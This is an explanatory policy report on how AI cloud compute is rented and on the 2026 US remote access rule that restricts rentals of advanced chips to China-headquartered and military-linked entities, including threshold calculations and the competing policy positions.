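# Restricting Access to AI Cloud Computing by Chinese Military-Linked and Other Entities of Concern

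## How AI computing power is rented, and why chip export controls did not cover it

Cloud compute is computing power that a customer rents over the internet from someone else's data center. AI work runs on specialised chips, and the most sought-after are designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, but for years afterwards Chinese companies could still lawfully rent the same chips in data centers outside China. Governments and analysts now disagree about whether to restrict these rentals for every company headquartered in China, only for companies linked to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), or for no one, as long as someone supervises the rentals. An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts some of these rentals.

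### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, describes how developers make one in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). They first design the arrangement of operations and write it in code. Before training, the program's outputs are largely meaningless. Training feeds large quantities of data through the program while an algorithm scores the outputs and adjusts the "model weights", the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. The finished weights are the valuable part, because much of the rest is public or fairly easy to reconstruct.

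Most of this arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip, often called a GPU (graphics processing unit, after its first use), performs thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor performs only a few. No single chip is fast enough to train a large model, so developers connect many into a cluster, with network links fast enough for the chips to exchange results throughout training. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 GPUs, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper also cites expert estimates that the number could reach millions of chips by 2030.

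Running a finished model to answer users' questions is called inference, and it does not change the model's weights. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, though a popular service may produce billions of answers. Inference is also easier to spread over separate machines, because each user's question can be processed independently. The same chips do both jobs, so a cluster that trains a model can later serve it to the public.

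### How a customer rents it

At the small end of the market, a company called Spheron advertises Nvidia's H100 chips for rent by the minute, without a contract. The customer opens an account, gets a login to a machine, and stops paying when the job ends. The provider assigns whichever machine is free from a shared pool.

Companies that train large models need thousands of chips in one place for months, and they reserve them in advance. Much of the capacity now being built in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have signed five- to seven-year contracts, according to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. A contract that long can underwrite the construction of the data center itself. The tenant often gets a dedicated cluster, a block of machines that nobody else uses during the lease.

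Tan gives two examples of how much these rentals vary in size. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip, for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model.

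The provider that signs the contract may not own all of the buildings and equipment it uses. One company may own the building and lease out space, power and cooling, which is called co-location. Another may own the servers inside. A reseller may rent those servers in bulk and then rent them to its own customers, so the owner of the chips may have dealt only with the reseller.

Contracts also differ in how much of the machine the customer controls:

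- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS)** is the rental of raw machines. The customer installs its own software and decides what to run. A company that wants to train its own large model usually rents in this form.
- **Platform as a service (PaaS)** adds a managed environment for building software. The provider looks after the operating system and the tools, and the customer brings code and data.
- **Software as a service (SaaS)** is a finished application, such as a chatbot in a web browser. The customer types and reads, and never touches the machine.

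### How an American export control works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Each control applies to an act involving an item, which can be a physical commodity, software or technical knowledge. BIS gives each sensitive type of item a classification number. The act can be an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. Whether it needs a licence depends on the item, destination, recipient and use. For advanced chips, the most important group of destinations is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran.

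The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to many items outside the United States. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists four categories of items "subject to the EAR": every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, foreign-made goods with enough US content, and certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of US technology or software. The last category can include an AI chip made in Taiwan that has never entered the United States. An Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data center therefore remains subject to US rules, and its owner needs a license to send it to Shenzhen.

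At first a Chinese company could try to avoid the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in a third country. In 2023 BIS applied the licence requirement worldwide to any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Since then, a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary has needed a licence to take delivery of advanced chips in Singapore, but it did not need one to rent them from a Singaporean company.

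Chips that require an export licence can sometimes still be sold to China. Rogelberg (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that Chinese buyers can legally import Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips but not the more powerful Blackwell models. This gap helps explain why renting computing power appeals to them.

### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips are advanced enough to control, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which weights a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles:

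TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations on their data sheets, one multiplication and one addition. The first two terms multiplied together therefore equal the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second, and the formula reduces to that figure times bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest product counts.

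Data sheets often quote speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the apparent rate. These figures must be halved to calculate TPP, which uses the ordinary, "dense" rate. *H100*, a specification page for the University of Tübingen's cluster, lists the standard server version of the chip at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, and half that without. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second.

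| Chip | Bit length | Dense operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| H100 | 16 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| B200 | 8 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| B200 | 16 | 2,250 | 36,000 |

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Halving the bit length doubles the speed of these chips, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different number format. The main chip control begins at a TPP of 4,800. An H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and a B200's is seven and a half times.

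TPP can also be used to compare stocks of different chips. One B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so Tencent's 15,000 B200s have a combined TPP of 540 million, or roughly 34,000 H100-equivalents. TPP does not account for memory or the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter a good deal in training.

### Why BIS held that renting out a computer does not export it

Before the AI chip controls existed, BIS set out the legal position on renting computing power in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question about how export rules apply to its business.

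In October 2008, a company wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about "grid" and "cloud" computing, then new, in which customers stored data or ran programs on a provider's machines. The company added that a provider could not see what application a customer was running. BIS based its reply of 13 January 2009, *Application of EAR to Grid and Cloud Computing Services* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009), on the wording of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to commodities, software and technology. It concluded that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any of these to the user. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software or technical manuals that are not public, that transmission is an export.

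A customer who trains a model on rented machines will want to download the resulting file of weights. BIS held that the provider is not the exporter of data that a user produces and takes away, because the user gets the main benefit of the transaction. A user abroad could not be the "exporter" either, since the EAR reserved that term for a person in the United States. So when the customer was foreign, the opinion did not clearly require anyone to apply for a licence. Because the service was outside the EAR, the provider also had no duty to ask a customer's nationality.

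Under the one restriction BIS kept, a US person may not perform any service, including renting out computing power, while knowing that it will directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the service will assist such work, but a provider that cannot see what its customers run will rarely have that awareness.

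The 2009 letter also addressed a limit on remote access that was already in the EAR. When an exporter shipped a powerful computer abroad under a particular licensing exemption, nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, could not use it "either physically or computationally". BIS decided that this limit did not apply to cloud services where nobody could tell which machine a given user had reached. That was a fair description of a shared pool in 2009, but it does not fit 15,000 identifiable chips that a provider sets aside for one tenant. The letter's main holding still applies, however large the cluster, because it rests on the fact that nothing is shipped.

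The opinion of 11 January 2011, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists as *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, concerned cloud providers' own staff. A "deemed export" occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. According to Latham & Watkins' summary of the opinion, a provider is not the exporter of its users' data and so needs no deemed-export licence for foreign technicians who can access that data. American law can therefore find an export where nothing crosses a border, but the deemed-export rule applies to the release of knowledge, and running calculations on a rented H100 does not teach a customer how to make the chip.

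On 13 November 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the reasoning to software as a service. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that a foreigner who uses an application on an American server without downloading it has not received an export of software, because the user sends data in and gets processed data back. This applied even to foreign government users of encryption software that they would have needed a licence to download.

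Latham & Watkins cautions that all three opinions were specific to their facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. Still, companies understood the opinions to be the law when BIS introduced the chip controls, which it wrote to regulate shipments of chips.

### The two routes this left open

The first route runs through host countries, meaning countries other than the United States and the customer's own. A Japanese or Malaysian company, or the local arm of an American one, lawfully imports the chips and rents them to a customer in China. BIS had a way to regulate this route, because the chips remain subject to the EAR abroad and the agency can attach conditions to an export licence. Tan notes that it had not historically done so. Shipments to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia generally did not require a licence, so BIS first had to write a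 rule requiring one before it could attach conditions.

The second route runs through data centers in the United States, where the agency has a more basic problem. A chip in Virginia is subject to the EAR, like every other item in the country, but selling it to a company that will operate it in Virginia is not an export. According to Tan, this is true even when the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. If renting out the chip is not an export either, no regulated act has taken place. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA), a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would make remote access itself a regulated act.

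Chinese companies mostly use data centers in host countries. Rogelberg reports an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that data centers in the United States supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. Tan suggests this is because the US government has more legal and practical means of collecting intelligence inside its own borders, and Chinese customers know it. They could use American data centers more if host countries became harder to use.

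### From the chip controls to the remote access rule

BIS issued the first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 to keep the chips from Chinese military and intelligence services. In October 2023 it revised the technical thresholds, extended the controls to more countries and added the headquarters test for buyers. Neither rule covered renting the chips' computing power.

The next attempt was much wider. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for lower-risk cases. Officials were to judge applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the quantity of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed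 models, whose developers keep them private, under export control for the first time. It aimed to steer large training clusters towards countries with a low risk of diversion, and worldwide licensing would have given BIS a say over such clusters before anyone built them.

Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration took eighteen months to replace the rule.

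The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule, took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. BIS thus regulates rentals by controlling the chips. The rule does not cover data centers in the United States. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads the rule as narrowing the old advisory opinions without overturning them. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's current position on the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies as contestable.

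There are three positions on what should come next. Some people would restrict access for every company headquartered in China, arguing that a rented chip computes as well as an owned one and that any Chinese company's AI may end up serving the PLA. Others would restrict only military-linked customers, arguing that these customers pose the danger and that a wider ban would sacrifice ordinary business for little gain in security. A third group would keep rental open under supervision, arguing that the US government can monitor Chinese companies that use American-controlled machines and cut off their access if necessary.

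## The case for restricting every company headquartered in China

Supporters of the broadest restriction argue that barring Chinese companies from buying advanced chips does little to limit their access to computing power if they can still rent the chips. A developer in Shanghai who rents an H100 in Malaysia gets the same computing power as someone who owns one. Supporters add that the PLA can end up using a model trained by an ordinary Chinese company, so a company's line of business is a poor guide to the danger.

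### Renting what one cannot buy

In his office's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026), Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who introduced RASA in the House of Representatives, argues that export controls on physical goods, as written, do not apply to remote access. He adds that controls "are only as strong as the weakest link". In its endorsement of the bill, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Washington advocacy group FDD Action says the law should treat cloud access to controlled technology exactly as it treats a physical shipment.

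Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, made the same argument about American providers in June 2026. A customer of Amazon, Microsoft or Google can use restricted chips without owning them, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Gottheimer accused China of dodging the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

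An owner of chips, unlike a renter, can resell them, take them apart, hand them to an army unit, or keep using them after falling out with the seller. These advantages do not matter much to a developer who wants to train a model, because training produces a file of weights that the developer can download and keep after the lease ends. A provider that later cancels the contract can prevent further training on its chips but cannot take back the downloaded weights.

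The claim that renting chips is equivalent to buying them is strongest for large training runs, which BIS says it most wants to prevent. The claim is weaker for inference, because a company that serves a chatbot from rented chips needs them every day. If the provider cuts it off, the service stops until the company finds other machines.

The House passed RASA by 369 votes to 22, and its Senate version has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, David McCormick and Ron Wyden. This shows broad support for giving BIS the power to act, but it does not necessarily show support for restricting every Chinese company, because a legislator who wanted to restrict only military suppliers could also vote for the bill. For example, if a Chinese firm wanted to rent a cluster in an overseas data center, the Commerce Department could require a licence if it found that the access put national security at risk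 (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025).

### From a civilian company to the army

The second half of the argument is about why the restriction should cover companies that make games or trade shares. When the House passed an earlier version of RASA in September 2024, its sponsors said that Chinese companies were using rented chips to develop AI for China's military, according to *House Passes Bill to End Export Control 'Loophole' for Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Moolenaar made a broader claim in the June statement, saying that China's AI buildup as a whole "fuels its military and surveillance ambitions".

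The reasoning depends on modern AI models being general-purpose and their weights being easy to copy. A model that can write software for a bank can also write software for an intelligence service. If a civilian developer gives the PLA a finished model or publishes it, the PLA can run it on chips it already has, without needing its own cloud contract. Checking who signed the developer's cloud contract would reveal only the civilian company.

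The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons in much the same way in the preamble to the remote access rule. It writes that large amounts of computing power can train and run models "capable of supporting" military and intelligence work, and it lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Because this argument is about what such models could do, it does not require evidence that a particular tenant has supplied the PLA. Supporters see this as a strength, since such evidence would probably emerge after the transfer had taken place.

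BIS also presents the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company already needs a licence to buy a cluster in Singapore, and supporters see no reason to let it rent one nearby without a licence.

### What the rule regulates

BIS had long held that renting out a computer is not an export, so it applied the new control to the chips. A new section of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The licence covers the shipment of the chips or a later change in how the data center uses them, not the lease itself.

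The new rule applies wherever the data center is located, and is aimed at cases such as a data center in Japan with a customer in Shenzhen. Some early coverage missed this. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described a restriction on data centers inside the embargoed countries, which were already under chip controls.

According to Morrison Foerster, the control mainly covers AI chips, which BIS classifies as 3A090, and the computers that contain them, classified as 4A090. It also covers equipment that contains an advanced chip but is classified differently because of another feature, such as encryption, along with the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip and has its own entry in the regulations.

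Ordinarily, a foreign-made product with only a small share of American content falls outside the EAR under the *de minimis* provisions. Exporters cannot rely on those provisions for this control, so an American chip remains controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A chip seller therefore gains nothing by not asking who the tenants will be. BIS expects sellers and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership, which is difficult. The knowledge test applies at the time of each transaction. If Nvidia sells to a distributor with no reason to suspect a Chinese tenant, and the distributor sells to an operator who has already signed one, the distributor may need a licence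 even though Nvidia did not.

The headquarters test covers any customer whose head office, or whose ultimate parent's head office, is in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese carmaker's design office in Munich is therefore covered. The customer's line of business and any military ties are irrelevant at this stage. The control also covers "direct or indirect" access, so a licence is still needed if the Chinese customer goes through a Singaporean reseller.

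The new rule can require a licence even when no chip crosses a border, because the EAR treats a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer. Suppose an operator in Jakarta imports chips for Indonesian banks and two years later signs a Chinese AI developer. That change needs a licence if the developer's share is large enough. The owner or operator of the data center, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain the licence, even if that party had no role in the original import.

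This lets BIS regulate rentals without declaring them to be exports. BIS also has to find out when a building abroad changes tenants, even though the change sends nothing through customs.

### The threshold

Access becomes "significant" when it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, that is, the TPP of all the chips added together. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives the limit in H100s and in B200s:

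12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

A data center could supply at most 757 H100s or 333 B200s without exceeding the limit. Manufacturers usually build these chips into servers of eight, so the practical maximum is 94 H100 servers (752 chips) or 41 B200 servers (328 chips). Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are 45 times the limit.

How much training a customer just below the line could do in 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, depends on the cluster's top speed and how much of that speed it sustains. TPP includes bit length, so dividing it by 16 gives the top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. The result is 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) operations per second. No training run sustains that speed, because chips wait for data and for one another, but 40% of it is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster.

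7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 7.776 × 10⁶ × 0.40 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The total is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ at 30% utilisation and about 2.9 × 10²⁴ at 50%. A developer that can train in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double these figures. They are the same for H100s and B200s because the rule limits the chips' combined speed, not their number.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024. It trained the model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips. A cluster of 757 H100s provides about 1.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so it would reach DeepSeek's total in about five months. That total excludes the computing power DeepSeek used for earlier research and failed experiments. Still, a Chinese company can stay below the threshold and train a model like V3, which was among the best openly available models at the end of 2024.

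It could not keep up with the leading developers of 2026. Even GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, took about 25,000 chips. These were widely reported to be A100s, the generation before the H100, which would put their combined TPP at about ten times the threshold.

The threshold of about 760 H100s per data center is a real obstacle to China matching the most capable American models. But it is far too high to stop a developer from training a model that recognizes vehicles in drone footage, which takes a small fraction of that capacity. It also limits the speed of computation rather than the total, so a customer who keeps the same cluster for a year gets four times as much computation as in 90 days.

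The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, so an operator cannot escape the limit by dividing one customer's chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites that operate as one because their networks let them pool machines, share work and keep copies of the same data. Large cloud companies build their networks to do this. The law firm suggests that these companies consider whether to keep the capacity for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

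Leases are added together only when the providers are linked, so a Chinese customer with modest leases from several unconnected providers may stay under the limit at each, whatever the total. Splitting the work across providers is a serious handicap for a single large training run, because the chips must exchange results constantly. It is much less of a problem for inference and small experiments.

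The rule's reach also depends on whether it adds together the chips used by different customers. The preamble refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country and in another to "companies". If fifty unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 20 H100s in the same data center, none would come near the threshold, but together they would use 1,000 chips, which is over it. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method as key subjects for industry comments, which are due to BIS by 19 January 2027.

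### Licences, exemptions and the five countries

Above the threshold, BIS will review applications case by case, with no announced presumption for or against approval. The Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes the rule as one "to block Chinese AI firms", and Moolenaar says in the same release that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale" to China. The rule would have that effect only if officials refused most applications.

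Buying chips is harder than renting them under the current rules. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved applications to sell certain chips to China, such as the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include a total processing performance below 21,000. The B200 is well above that limit, so a company in China that wants to buy B200s still faces a presumption of denial. A Japanese provider that wants to rent it the same chips gets case-by-case review, and needs no licence for the first 333. Anyone who believes that renting chips is equivalent to buying them has reason to find the rule too lenient.

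BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to China's internet companies, for which recommendation is a core business. To apply it, someone must establish that a cluster is ranking videos and not training a language model.

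A separate part of the rule covers five countries where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may be passed on to a forbidden buyer. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence even if no Chinese customer will use them, unless they are going to a company headquartered in the United States. BIS can therefore review other companies' data centers there before the chips arrive, including those too small to reach the rental threshold. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

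According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exception for American companies also covers their foreign subsidiaries and requires monthly reports. These companies must still comply with § 744.24. An American provider in Malaysia can import chips to serve American customers without a licence, but it needs one before it rents a large cluster to a Chinese company.

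The following cases show how the two requirements combine. In each, no one involved is on the Entity List (BIS's list of restricted foreign organisations), and the chips are not for a recommender system.

| Arrangement | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Japanese provider imports 5,000 B200s for a Chinese AI developer | Yes | 180 million TPP, 15 times the threshold |
| The same provider imports 300 B200s for the developer, its only customer from a D:5 country | No | 10.8 million TPP, below the threshold |
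| A Malaysian company imports 300 B200s for Malaysian customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American company imports 5,000 B200s to Malaysia for American customers | No | Exception for US-headquartered companies, with monthly reports |
| The American company later rents 1,000 of those chips to a Chinese developer | Yes | Change of use, 36 million TPP |
| An American company rents out 5,000 B200s in Virginia to a Chinese developer | No | The chips never leave the United States |

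### Existing services and the dispute over past ones

Many large rentals were already running when the rule appeared. A data center that was already supplying more than the threshold to Chinese customers has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would affect its future chip purchases, so the threat will matter more to a company that plans to expand than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

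Lawyers disagree with BIS about whether such services were lawful. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. The disagreement stems from two lines of authority that BIS developed separately. BIS treated renting computing power as a service outside the EAR in its advisory opinions, but its headquarters test required a licence for chips "destined for" a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world.

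One example is a Malaysian operator that bought 5,000 chips to fulfil one Chinese tenant's five-year contract. Under the first line of authority, the operator needed no licence because it owned the chips and was not Chinese. But someone could argue that the chips were destined for the tenant from the start.

In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the headquarters test for purchases still applied, even though it had moved the test into the AI Diffusion Rule, which it no longer enforced. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, found "some comfort" in that guidance for "bona fide operators" of data centers. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, states more definitely that before November American controls did not bar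 data centers from providing remote access to places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

The campaign for restriction could make it harder for BIS to penalise earlier rentals. Lawler and FDD Action spent months telling Congress that the law had a loophole and that Chinese companies were using it. If they were right, most of those rentals were lawful, and an operator facing a penalty could quote Lawler and FDD Action in its defence.

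### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the National Security Council (the president's committee of security advisers) and the Treasury Department ordered and wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

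The statement came during a public quarrel. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). Trump left the same day for Asia, expecting to meet Xi Jinping there.

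Who wrote the rule may affect how well it works, though not whether renting chips is equivalent to buying them. BIS must now interpret terms that other departments chose, process the licence applications and investigate violations. It also had no public comments to draw on, because the government issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and is taking comments only now that the rule is in force. An ordinary consultation might have revealed some of the uncertainty about aggregation. Case-by-case review could also let the same quarrel continue over individual licences, with one department worried about chips and another about trade talks.

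### The gap inside the United States

One objection is that the rule applies only to chips outside the United States. A Chinese company that needs a licensed provider to rent 5,000 B200s in Japan can rent them in Virginia without any licence. If access to that much computing power threatens national security, it is hard to see why the threat should disappear when the chips are in the United States.

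Supporters of restriction mostly accept the point and blame the current statute. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) that BIS does not treat cloud services as exports. BIS would therefore need RASA to regulate remote access to a chip that never leaves the country. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill for this reason in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, though it considers the Senate text's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

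They can also reply that BIS has dealt with the larger part of the problem first, since American data centers are estimated to supply only about 13% of China's remote access to American chips. This reply holds for now, but the estimate reflects a market in which renting chips in Malaysia was easy. The rule has made that harder without restricting rentals in Virginia. A Chinese developer that would rather avoid American jurisdiction may accept it once the alternative is a cluster of 333 chips.

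The gap limits what the rule can achieve alone, but it does not refute the argument for a broad restriction. Keeping Chinese companies away from large clusters requires both the rule and the bill, which the Senate has not passed.

### Companies with no military tie

The other main objection is that a headquarters test restricts thousands of companies to reach a few. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that INF Tech, the finance and science start-up that rented Blackwell chips in Indonesia, denies doing military work. If each of its 2,304 chips performed like a B200, they would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. Under the new rule, INF Tech's provider would need a licence on the same terms as a missile designer's provider, unless the designer was already on a restricted list.

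Critics of such rentals point to military-civil fusion, the Chinese state policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Even if INF Tech's denial is honest, they argue, the company might not be free to refuse if the state later asked for its models. A test based on current military links would miss a company that the PLA approached after it had passed. A test based on headquarters avoids this problem and is much easier to apply, since the location of a company's head office is usually public and its military contracts often are not.

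This answer shows that a transfer is possible, but not how often one happens or how much the PLA gains from it. The same reasoning would cover every Chinese company in any industry with a military use, from shipbuilding to batteries, and the United States does not restrict all of those. To justify singling out computing power, supporters of the restriction must also argue that advanced AI matters enough to the military balance for even a modest chance of transfer to outweigh the lost business, as many of them believe.

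BIS accepted this argument only in part. By exempting recommender systems, it accepted that some computing by Chinese companies is harmless enough to leave unrestricted, and by choosing case-by-case review, it left room for a provider to show that a particular tenant's computing is too. A supporter of the restriction can defend the exemption by arguing that a system for ranking videos is too specialised to help design a weapon. INF Tech could argue the same about a model that only prices bonds, but it would have to do so through its provider's licence application, and there is no published standard for what would be enough.

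## The case for restricting only military-linked customers

Supporters of a narrower restriction want providers to distinguish between a start-up that prices bonds and an institute that designs missiles for the PLA. The November rule's headquarters test does not make this distinction. Under their proposal, a provider would refuse any customer that works for the PLA, however small the order, and keep renting to everyone else.

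One argument for restricting only military-linked customers is the harm that broader controls could do. Tan expects them to reduce providers' revenue, anger host governments by extending American rules to infrastructure on their soil, and perhaps push foreign data centers towards Chinese chips. A narrower rule would keep most of the sales, but it would save providers less work than it seems to, because they would still have to check every Chinese customer to find the few that serve the military.

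Allies may also find a narrow rule easier to accept, since many already control exports based on military use. The European Union's dual-use regulation, for example, can require a licence for goods that are not on a control list if the buyer intends them for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A Malaysian minister could more easily defend denying cloud access to a missile institute than to an online shop.

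A ban on only military customers would be stricter than the November rule in one respect, because it would have no allowance like that rule's 757 H100s. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Tan would start with strict identity checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and would audit other renters only when they rent more than a set amount of computing power.

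### Five definitions of "military-linked"

American law has no single test for a military-linked company. Five instruments come close, and each serves a different purpose.

| Instrument | Legal test | Who decides | What it forbids without a licence or outright | Does it touch cloud service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the organisation has acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy | A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury | Supplying it with items subject to the EAR | Not clearly, since rental supplies a service |
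| Military End-User List | Armed forces, national police, or anyone whose work is meant to support military equipment | The same committee names some; suppliers must judge the rest | Supplying Chinese military users with a set range of items | Not clearly, for the same reason |
| Military-intelligence controls | Intelligence and reconnaissance bodies of the armed forces, and work on military equipment that supports them | BIS names some; suppliers must judge the rest | Supplying any item subject to the EAR, and any support by a US person | Yes, if a US person knowingly provides it |
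| Section 1260H list | Ownership by, control by or affiliation with the PLA or certain state bodies, or a contribution to military-civil fusion; the company must also operate in the United States | The Pentagon | Pentagon contracts with the company | Only when the Pentagon is the buyer |
| Treasury investment list (NS-CMIC) | Work in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors, or ownership ties to a company that does such work | The Treasury, consulting the State Department and, where it sees fit, the Pentagon | Americans' purchases of the company's publicly traded securities | No |

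BIS can add an organisation to the Entity List for anything that harms American security or foreign policy, including human rights abuses, so a listing does not prove a military tie. The list does, however, include some companies without army contracts. In December 2024 BIS added companies partly for supporting military-civil fusion, including by making advanced chips in China, according to Holland & Knight (2024).

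The Entity List also restricts the supply of items, and BIS has long treated renting out computing power as a service rather than a supply of items. If a provider imported chips specifically for a listed tenant, BIS could argue that the tenant was the chips' end user. That argument is weaker for chips the provider already had. Supporters of a narrow restriction therefore need a new rule, or RASA, almost as much as supporters of a broad one do.

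The military end-user and military-intelligence controls apply to any entity that meets their definitions, and the names BIS publishes are only examples. The controls cover an unnamed PLA unit as fully as a named one, so a provider that only checks its customers' names against a list may miss a restricted customer.

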